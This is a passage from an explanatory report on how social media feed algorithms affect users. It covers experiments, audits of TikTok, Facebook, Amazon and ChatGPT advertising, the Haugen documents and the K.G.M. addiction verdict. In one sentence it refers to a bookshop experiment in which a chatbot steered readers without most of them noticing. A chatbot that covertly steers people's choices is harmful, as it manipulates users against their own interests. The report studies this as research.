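Earlier research with Meta had suggested that feed algorithms had little influence on political views. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, views on issues or political knowledge.

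The fall in use is relevant to Crook's argument about overuse because it shows that a learned ranking keeps people on an app longer than a fixed one does. But Fortune (2023) reports that people spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead, so they may not have gained time for their other goals.

Other experiments in the project also left attitudes unchanged. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users in which researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed. Fortune reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, used the findings to defend the company's platforms.

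Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), discusses a more recent paper from the project in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months, researchers filtered the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users, removing posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Beliefs, trust in the media and polarisation did not change. Rizoiu points out, however, that this removed only about 3 of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. Such sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of users saw from pages and groups. Researchers found no effect among heavy consumers either, but the estimates for them are less precise.

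### Why removing an algorithm may show nothing

The participants in Guess and colleagues' study had already been using the algorithm when the study began. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of experiment to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would still speak the language afterwards, but that would not show that Duolingo had taught them nothing.

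Guess and colleagues therefore tested only the effect of turning Facebook's algorithm off, which matches one half of the X experiment. Neither study found that turning the algorithm off changed political attitudes. It is unknown whether turning Facebook's algorithm on would have changed them, and it would be hard to find out now because few people have used Facebook without it.

The timing of the Meta experiments caused a different problem. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to Facebook's feed. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* explains that they were meant to slow viral content and increase moderation of inflammatory posts. For part of the study, participants who kept the algorithm were therefore not using its ordinary version.

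*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during the emergency changes. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, but had not reported those changes. Part of the difference between the feeds may have come from these temporary changes.

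For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the same amount of algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the clean-up had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), or 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer. This estimate is rough. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment, or larger, because election falsehoods may have surged at the same time. Meta has not disclosed when most of the measures began or what each one did.

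The emergency measures bear less directly on the finding about attitudes. Because of them, the study compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean algorithm, so it could have missed any effect the ordinary algorithm had. Past exposure is the stronger reason to doubt the null result, because the X experiment shows that turning an algorithm on can have a different effect from turning it off.

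One remedy is the feed without profiling that European law requires the largest platforms to offer. The null result in these experiments suggests that people who choose it are unlikely to change their political views within a few months.

An algorithm can also affect people who don't use it, because it influences what others share and, as Milli and colleagues note, what they post. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which a message about voting led to 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. An experiment that measured only the first group would have missed most of the effect.

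Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate such effects with a model fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 (*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*). When they simulated a chronological feed for everyone, the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlapped more in every month. The model covers who retweets whom, so it does not show whether opinions would change.

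### Re-ranking feeds to reduce hostility

Researchers can also rearrange what an algorithm has chosen instead of removing the algorithm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move posts up or down X's feed if they expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Over ten days, this changed affective polarisation by about 2.1 points, measured as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States in recent decades.

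This effect was larger than in the Meta experiments even though the participants had used X's algorithm before, so people can still be influenced after past exposure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that the extension worked better because it acted directly on hostile posts, whereas changing the algorithm or the mix of sources alters many things at once.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method for longer and on more platforms. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five new rankings, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 American election. One ranking promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning. A second also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added, respectively, posts that defied party stereotypes,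 posts likely to appeal to both parties, and news from credible outlets.

Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth narrowed by about 1.5 points. Individually, only the ranking that added news (0.044 standard deviations) and the one that also demoted insults and outrage (0.042) had statistically significant effects. People became warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own. The study found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

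These effects are small, and the average was barely statistically significant. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The same rankings might have larger effects if they applied everywhere and creators adapted to them.

The new rankings also reduced active use only slightly on Facebook and Reddit, by about 22 and 12 seconds a day, and increased it by 19 seconds on X. This complicates Crook's assumption that platforms funded by advertising in effect maximise time spent. If outsiders could raise desktop use while making the feed less divisive, X's own ranking was not getting as much time from those users as it could have. X may have been pursuing something else, such as replies or phone use, or it may have been trying to maximise time and doing it poorly.

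Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations on average and by 0.068 with the ranking that added news. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant, and that some rankings may have displaced posts people valued. The researchers chose the aim of reducing hostility. Many users might share that aim, but a ranking that makes people less partisan without asking them first also steers them. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' own answers comes closer to serving their stated wishes.

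### Change, harm and intent

The X experiment is good evidence that a feed changed people, at least active American users who had been avoiding the algorithm in 2023. It also comes close to testing Crook's third condition, since it compares a learned ranking with a fixed one. But "For You" also adds posts from accounts that people don't follow, so some of the effect may come from the wider choice of posts rather than from how well the system learns what each person responds to.

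It is much less clear whether the change went against people's own goals. Someone who thinks differently about Ukraine after seven weeks may feel misled or better informed, and the researchers did not ask which. Participants' wellbeing did not change, and their higher use of X would count as harm only if they had wanted to use it less. The best hint of a conflict is that the algorithm cut posts from news organisations by more than half, although around 70% of participants said they used X for hard news. They may still have got news from other accounts. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask people about their goals at the start.

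An experiment of this kind reveals even less about what the operator intended. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the political shift was a by-product of the pursuit of attention, because the engaging political posts that the algorithm promoted happened to be more conservative in that setting. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. But they accept that such effects can depend on an owner's preferences, and Musk endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment.

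X may also have made a mistake. MediaPost (2026) reported in July that X had fixed a fault that may have filled people's feeds with posts from accounts they did not follow. Participants would have seen the same posts and given the same answers whether X had favoured conservatives on purpose, favoured engagement or made an error. Published code can narrow the possibilities by showing what X rewards. Finding out why X chose those rewards would take internal records or testimony from the people who chose them.

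## Audits of deployed systems and why harm is hard to detect

An audit tests a system that people already use, usually from outside and without access to its code or objective. The experiments on X and Facebook measured how a feed changes people, but most audits measure only what a system shows, to whom and in what order. Auditors get this evidence by running test accounts, collecting data from volunteers, analysing an operator's logs, or inspecting a company's internal controls.

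### Automated test accounts

In a test-account audit, software controls an account, simulates an interest by watching and liking what the auditor has chosen, and records everything the system shows it. If two accounts differ only in what they watch and like, any difference between their feeds beyond chance is the system's response to that behavior.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts through US internet connections, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. Most accounts took one side of one topic (flat earth, vaccination, climate change or US politics). Each account searched for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos supporting its side. A day later, it began scrolling TikTok's "For You" feed for up to an hour a day. GPT-4.1, a language model, classified every video from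 its description and a transcript. The account watched videos that matched its topic and side, and skipped most others after a second or two. It also watched any cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison.

In accounts that started with an interest in both cooking and a polarising topic, cooking quickly took over. The table covers the 32 accounts that started with only a polarising topic, eight per topic.

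| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days, eight accounts together | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | Cooking passed half of the feed towards the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead of cooking, which levelled off at about a quarter |

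Accounts that took one side in US politics mostly saw that side, with no drift over time, so TikTok did not draw the test accounts steadily deeper into every divisive subject. The four accounts from January watched both sides equally, but their feeds leaned heavily to the left and moved slightly further left over nine days. Some audits around the 2024 election had found a push to the right. Pecher and colleagues suspect that American news at the time partly explains the difference.

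The accounts' behaviour may partly explain why the system recommended cooking videos more than vaccine videos. The accounts watched every cooking video but skipped vaccine videos from the other side, so if the system could not easily tell the sides apart, a cooking video was more likely to be watched.

A test account also has no real user who could lose sleep, act against their own goals or watch more than they meant to. It can therefore reveal a pattern in a feed but cannot test Crook's first condition, that a user comes to harm. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) makes accounts more lifelike by giving a language model an age, a city, a race, a level of education and one of nine political types. The account then does what the model predicts such a person would do, which may differ from what real people do.

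### Donated data

Volunteers can supply records of real use. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, asked 1,115 American Facebook users for their age, gender, ethnicity and lists of the pages and groups they followed. The researchers sampled a tenth of the 251,220 pages and groups listed and retrieved 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023. About 18% of what a typical user could have seen from these sources was political, and people over 55 could have seen much more political content than people under 25.

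An auditor can see from these data what people chose to follow, but not which posts Facebook's ranking then showed them. In 2021 and 2022, only 30–40% of what people viewed in their feeds came from sources they followed.

Some donated data more closely reflects what participants saw on screen. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) paired the advertisements participants received with their opinions of them. Older participants were more likely to get deceptive and clickbait advertisements. Asking people to judge what they saw brings an audit closer to measuring harm, though someone can dislike an advertisement without acting on it.

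People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who refuse. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that, among established ChatGPT users, those who donated their histories had a median of 0.252 conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for those who did not. The two groups may still have used ChatGPT for different purposes, since people with embarrassing conversations have the most reason to keep them private.

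### Platform logs

An operator's logs cover all users, including those who would never volunteer for a study. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

For 11,440 of the clicks, the logs held a list of articles recommended to that reader on the same day. The clicked article was on the list 11.29% of the time. To calculate how often this would happen by chance, Park pooled all the articles that the app had recommended to anyone that day. If a reader's list had 20 of the 200 articles in the pool, a clicked article from the pool had a 10% chance of being on the list. The average chance was 9.13%. Lists based on what the app recommended most to other readers would have reached 9.52%, less than two percentage points below the personalised lists. Most clicks came through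 other parts of the app, such as its headline sections, which supplied 65.4%.

Park's other results show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Result | What it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Readers whose most-clicked category was among their stated interests | 77%, against 62% after shuffling interests between readers | Stated interests describe readers fairly well |
| Average overlap between stated interests and the three most-clicked categories | 0.23 out of 1 | Stated interests describe readers badly |
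| Share taken by the largest category | 37% of recommendations, 69% of clicks | The app offers variety and readers ignore it |
| Gap in variety, after comparing equal numbers of recommendations and clicks | 0.010 for readers with at least ten clicks | Readers hardly narrow what the app offers |
| Gap in concentration, after the same adjustment | 0.082 for readers with enough data | Readers do narrow it somewhat |

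The first two results can both be true. Suppose a reader lists politics, sport, health and technology as interests but mostly clicks on politics, crime and weather. Politics is the top category in both lists, but it is also the only one of the six categories they share, an overlap of 0.17. In the last two rows, the variety measure is entropy, which is highest when categories have equal shares, while the concentration measure is the sum of the squared shares, which gives more weight to a dominant category. An operator could publish only the row that looked best without reporting anything false.

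The logs record the lists the app generated, but not whether a list reached the screen or came before the click. A click does not show how long someone read or whether they were glad they had read it. Only authorised staff could use the raw logs, so outsiders cannot check the results.

### Official audits

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms hire auditors who can interview staff and inspect samples of code and internal settings. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round of these audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed a standard whose methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but the same can't be assumed of a recommender that keeps learning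 from new data.

EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram used nearly identical methods and reached nearly identical conclusions. The apps have the same owner and may share settings, but their users behave differently, so the similarity suggests that EY mainly checked whether controls existed. One rule requires platforms to let users change how a recommender works for them. EY confirmed that Meta's users could easily find and change the setting, and gave Meta a positive conclusion. KPMG tried to check whether changing TikTok's setting had properly altered its recommendations throughout the period, could not get enough evidence, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. A platform can therefore get a worse result because its auditor applied a harder test.

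The act also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. Meta's auditors accepted the ages users had stated. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform could tell minors from adults, but they gave no method or figures.

Even a thorough check of compliance with the Digital Services Act's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling could miss much of the advertising children see. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit in which six TikTok accounts, some posing as minors, encountered 7,095 videos in ten days. The minors' accounts received fewer advertisements in total, but many of those lacked proper labels and closely matched the account's interests. Solarova and colleagues explain that the act counts something as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform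 to promote it, so the ban does not cover posts that a brand pays an influencer directly to make.

Solarova and colleagues want official auditors to use test accounts as well. Two of the researchers worked on the TikTok audit of polarising topics, so they have some stake in the method. The team read only the public reports, and the confidential annexes may describe stronger tests.

### Does Amazon rank its own products too high?

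Anyone can search Amazon for batteries and note which brand comes first. It is harder to tell whether Amazon's own brand should be first, because putting it there helps the customer if it is cheaper and just as good.

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) describes two ways to control for legitimate reasons Amazon's products might rank higher. The first uses products that both Amazon and other companies sell. At any moment, one seller holds the "buy box" and gets the sale when a customer clicks the main button. If the same product ranks higher when Amazon holds the box, product quality can't be the reason, although faster delivery might be. The second compares Amazon Basics products, which only Amazon sells, with similar own-brand products from other companies, after adjusting for differences that could fairly affect the ranking.

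An auditor who ignores past sales can mistake real popularity for favouritism, but adjusting for sales can hide favouritism. If Amazon's batteries sold well last year because Amazon had put them at the top of its rankings, adjusting for those sales will make their high ranking this year look innocent.

Paid placements can hide favouritism too. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) counted how often Amazon recommended 5,352 products, including 17 of its own brands. Amazon's brands averaged 520 recommendations in sponsored slots and 46 in ordinary ones, so an auditor who looked only at unpaid recommendations would have missed most of the promotion. Amazon pays itself when it advertises on its own site, but it gives up what another seller would have paid. Seventeen products are a small sample, and the counts don't show whether customers bought anything worse as a result.

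Evidence of intent has to come from outside the audits. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) cites a 2021 Reuters investigation, based on documents, which reported that Amazon had rigged search results to promote its own brands. The US government's lawsuit against Amazon also concerns how the company ranks products.

### Who sees advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It labels ads and displays them apart from the answer. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) reports that a custom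 language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs the auctions and places the ads.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the chatbot's advertisements. The study, carried out with Ro Encarnación, used 91 test accounts representing different incomes and ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Poorer accounts saw more advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so a difference of $50,000 made the odds nearly two-thirds lower for the richer account (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

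The audit cannot show what caused the link with income. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. Seeing more advertisements isn't necessarily harmful, because advertising pays for a service that poorer people might otherwise go without.

The researchers also found that advertisements were clearly separate from answers, so OpenAI was following the part of its rule that users can see. Checking whether advertising influences the content of the answers is much harder. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users can't tell whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product without access to its training data or methods.

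OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages, which makes a partial test possible. An auditor could ask the same shopping questions from many accounts with advertisements on and many with them off, then compare how often the answers recommended current advertisers. A consistent difference would be strong evidence that OpenAI was breaking its rule. Finding no difference would be less informative, since a slant in the underlying model would affect both groups equally. The auditor would have to use ChatGPT itself. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI product recommendations has instead used developers' interfaces and questions that researchers wrote.

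### Why harm is hard to detect

People never see the feed or answer they would otherwise have had. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) had to infer it from comparisons. Reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations fell by 78% over those years. To test whether readers had simply lost interest, the researchers looked at 21 other pages, such as Walmart's and the NFL's, and found that reactions to them had risen. The news organisations had not cut back on posting, and visits to a subset of their websites had stayed fairly steady. Together, these comparisons make a change in Facebook's ranking the most likely explanation. Someone scrolling Facebook would have seen less news, without the data to work out why.

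Results from one group of users may also be a poor guide to another. An auditor who tested TikTok only with climate videos would have concluded that it quickly drops divisive topics, while one who tested only politics would have concluded the opposite. An average across all users can hide a badly served minority, such as the older people who received more deceptive advertisements on Facebook.

A clear pattern in recommendations can be consistent with several objectives. TikTok may have dropped vaccine videos to limit misinformation, or because it expected cooking videos to hold attention better. Pecher and colleagues compared the most popular hashtags and found that vaccines and US politics were both very popular, so popularity alone doesn't explain why TikTok treated them differently. But accounts with an interest in flat-earth claims kept getting them for several days, which would be surprising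 under a general policy against misinformation. TikTok's own explanations of its recommendations don't help much. For example, Solarova and colleagues cite a study of accounts that had never posted a comment, in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos".

Small effects on many choices are hard to see in any one of them. In Park's news app, the gap between 11.29% and 9.13% amounts to about 247 clicks among all readers in six months. No reader could have noticed it, and even with 11,440 clicks, the margin of error ran from 0.64 to 4.37 percentage points. If a shop's ranking cost each customer 50 cents an order, ten million customers who each placed 40 orders a year would lose $200 million in total, but each would lose $20 and probably never find out. Most readers in the bookshop experiment similarly failed to notice the chatbot's steering.

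Operators also change their systems faster than researchers can study them. The study of ChatGPT's advertisements came out on 5 August 2026. A week later, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules for the fourth time since March. In February, OpenAI had excluded all advertisements near health topics. Longer studies face more changes. Talaga and colleagues counted 399 policy announcements by Facebook and its parent company between 2016 and 2025, and 11 points at which reactions to news shifted.

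Finally, the operator controls much of the evidence. Zaman and colleagues needed Facebook's approval for each kind of data their volunteers shared. They collected the posts with CrowdTangle, which Meta closed in August 2024, and CrowdTangle's terms prevent them from publishing the full raw data. An operator may also recognise a test and treat it differently. Pecher and colleagues made their automated accounts pause before skipping a video to look human, and TikTok banned none of the accounts. TikTok may never have recognised them, or it may have recognised them and left them alone. The researchers accept that TikTok may treat new automated accounts differently from ordinary ones.

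### What the law lets researchers see

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. To qualify, researchers must study systemic risks in the EU, among other conditions. Pecher and colleagues argue that this provision also allowed them to run automated accounts, which TikTok's terms forbid. That is a generous reading, because the accounts collected personalised feeds, which are not obviously public, and did so over American internet connections.

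Researchers have had trouble getting access to public data on several platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had imposed burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to request non-public data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and their plans for keeping the data secure before it sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if the request would endanger security or reveal confidential information such as trade secrets. This route could in principle give outsiders logs like those Park used, or the results of an operator's own experiments. It would help most in comparing what real users saw with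 what they would have seen under a different ranking, which is where test accounts and volunteers are least useful. The audits described above all relied on other methods.

People can also request their own data from a service of any size under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users obtained their conversation histories this way and donated them. Researchers don't need the operator's approval for their project, but they have to recruit every participant, and a conversation history contains only the answers that ChatGPT gave.

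## Court cases, internal documents and regulators' findings

Auditors can record what a feed shows people, but they can rarely find out why its operator built it that way. A court can order a company to hand over emails and internal research, and lawyers can question its executives under oath. Even so, some of the most detailed public evidence of how an operator chose its ranking weights came from a leak.

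### Facebook's weights

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the US authorities and the Wall Street Journal. Some concerned a change to the news feed in January 2018, which Facebook had presented as a way to promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. According to the Journal, after the change a like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. An argument with ten significant comments could therefore earn a post as many points as 300 likes.

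Staff noticed the results, and internal memos described misinformation and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The Washington Post reported that the angry face was among the reactions worth five points, and that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing this reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and used Facebook as much as before.

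Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted an angrier feed in 2018, so the problem began with an objective that suited users badly. Once the data scientists had reported their findings, Facebook kept any extra weight on anger by choice. If activity really did not fall after that weight was removed, Facebook had been gaining very little from it. Managers expected other fixes to reduce engagement more. When staff proposed a broader change in 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not approve it if it meant a "material tradeoff" with the engagement measure, according to a memo.

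### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent in the first social media addiction case to reach a jury. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, report that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child, and she attributed anxiety, depression, self-harm and distress about her appearance partly to the apps. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

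Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll (a feed with no end), autoplay and notifications, which they said the companies had built to hook young users. They did not sue over particular posts or videos. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet companies from most claims about what their users post.

Reuters reported that the lawyers also showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out to increase the time people spent on the app by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had since changed its approach. According to another Meta document quoted by NPR, to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". Crook had to infer from Meta's business model that its systems are optimized for something close to time spent. The emails are direct evidence of that goal for 2014 and 2015.

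The jury answered yes to all seven questions on the court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube. In the first two, it found that YouTube was negligent in its design or operation and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings. The jury found that YouTube knew, or should have known, that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this. It also found that a reasonable company would have warned people, and that YouTube's failure to do so was a substantial factor in the harm. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question, according to Good Morning America.

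The findings on warnings resemble Crook's fourth condition, under which the harm depends on the user's failure to recognise the system for what it is, but the danger at issue was the design's effect on children. Nobody asked whether K.G.M. took the app for a tool or an agent. A warning could also have protected her without making her any more careful, by alerting an adult who could take the apps away. In ruling that the case should go to trial, Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) cited testimony from her mother, who learned of the dangers from a television programme long after K.G.M. had started using the apps. She said that if she had known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone".

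MLex reports that the jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, and the same amounts again in punitive damages. The punitive award is stronger evidence of what the companies knew, because a company can be negligent without knowing about a risk it should have recognised. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from K.G.M.'s lawyers, quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. YouTube appealed within days of Meta.

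### How much turned on the recommender

Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, explains that the jury could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M., but only for harm from the design or operation of the platform, such as infinite scroll on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube. Jurors still heard about the recommenders. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* says the plaintiff's complaints included systems that continuously select material to hold a user's attention.

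The features and the recommender are hard to separate in practice. Arturo Béjar, who built safety tools at Facebook and later advised Instagram, gives an example in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Instagram used to tell people "you're all caught up" when they reached the end of their new posts. It later added suggested posts underneath so people could keep scrolling, with the recommender providing an endless supply.

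YouTube's defence raises a similar problem. According to YouTube's figures, K.G.M. averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, the part of YouTube with infinite scroll. If that is right, infinite scroll can explain little of her use of YouTube, and autoplay has to explain more. But autoplay starts whichever video the recommender has picked, and a child would presumably find it easier to stop if that video were dull.

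Béjar also said that infinite scroll and autoplay "were designed to increase the amount of time spent" and had no meaningful safety review. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Purpose Mode, a browser extension that can remove infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations from social media sites. Participants using it spent an average of about 21 fewer minutes a day on those sites. The study was small, and because the extension could remove all three features, the average does not show how much of the reduction came from removing recommendations.

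Jurors found that infinite scroll and autoplay could do serious harm, but they had no authority to decide whether these features would have harmed K.G.M. if everyone had seen the same feed. The verdict therefore provides little evidence on Crook's third condition, that the harm depends on abilities such as learning and flexibility.

### A product or a publication

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the verdict relies on a false distinction between social media posts and how a service presents them. In *Comments on the Jury Verdict* (2026), on his blog, he argues that social media consists of other people's posts and that how to present them is a publisher's editorial decision. He told Scientific American that if plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over the presentation, they will always do so, and the law will protect nobody. In his view, companies would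 then redesign their services for everyone, including communities that benefit from them and had no voice in the trial.

Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt, who argues that the harm must come from content, because nobody would get addicted to an Instagram that kept its infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications but showed only videos of paint drying. Others object that trying to hold an audience is nothing new. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, quoted by Calvert, notes that novels and television series use cliffhangers for the same reason.

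K.G.M.'s lawyers answered that a case is not necessarily about content just because the harm could not have happened without it. Kuhl accepted this, noting in her pretrial ruling that courts had repeatedly rejected the idea that a company is immune whenever the harm would not have happened without someone else's post. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll itself harmed her, and whether it did was a factual question for the jury.

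Platformer reverses Masnick's thought experiment by imagining a feed that is still full of posts about eating disorders and self-harm, but where people must tap a button to see each post, and autoplay and notifications are off. Platformer expects that fewer people would be harmed, which seems likely. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, uses a slot machine as his comparison instead of a cliffhanger. His slot machine keeps track of your favourite games, buzzes in your pocket when your friends start playing, and spins again unless you opt out.

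Both thought experiments can be right, because the harm may require compelling posts and a design that makes them hard to leave. The distinction between content and design is clear for autoplay, since a video is the same whether or not it starts by itself. But changing which post a recommender shows next changes both the design and the content, as Platformer concedes. Goldman's objection is therefore strongest against claims about recommenders.

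American courts have not settled how to treat recommendations. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to her. According to the Daily Journal, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own speech, so Section 230, which covers other people's speech, did not block the claim. But this classification can also strengthen a free speech defence, because the First Amendment may protect a company's own speech.

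### The evidence on addiction

The other main objection is scientific. In an editorial that Calvert quotes, the Wall Street Journal pointed out that most children who use social media don't have severe problems, and that K.G.M. had experienced domestic abuse, which can make a child more vulnerable to mental illness. Meta noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her difficulties. Goldman says there was some evidence that social media had helped her cope. Whether heavy use counts as addiction is disputed, and no trial can test how the same child would have fared without Instagram.

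The plaintiff answered partly on legal grounds, since she had to show only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, even if it had other causes. An expert witness, whose evidence the companies had tried to exclude, concluded that features like autoplay could cause such harm. A small average effect across all children would also not rule out a large effect on her. Self-control problems varied widely even among the adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, and a child with an unhappy home may find an endless feed especially hard to leave.

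That is a good answer on behalf of K.G.M., but the more her vulnerability explains why the apps harmed her, the less we can conclude from her case about children without it.

### New Mexico and the states' settlement

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its apps and enabled the sexual exploitation of children. Recommenders had a larger part in this case than in the Los Angeles one. Platformer reports that the case focused on recommendation algorithms and on Meta's failure to police suspicious movements of children between apps. It also touched on encrypted messages, which Platformer considers the most alarming part because encryption protects everyone's privacy. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the New Mexico court later ordered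 Meta to make design changes that partly match those in a much larger settlement.

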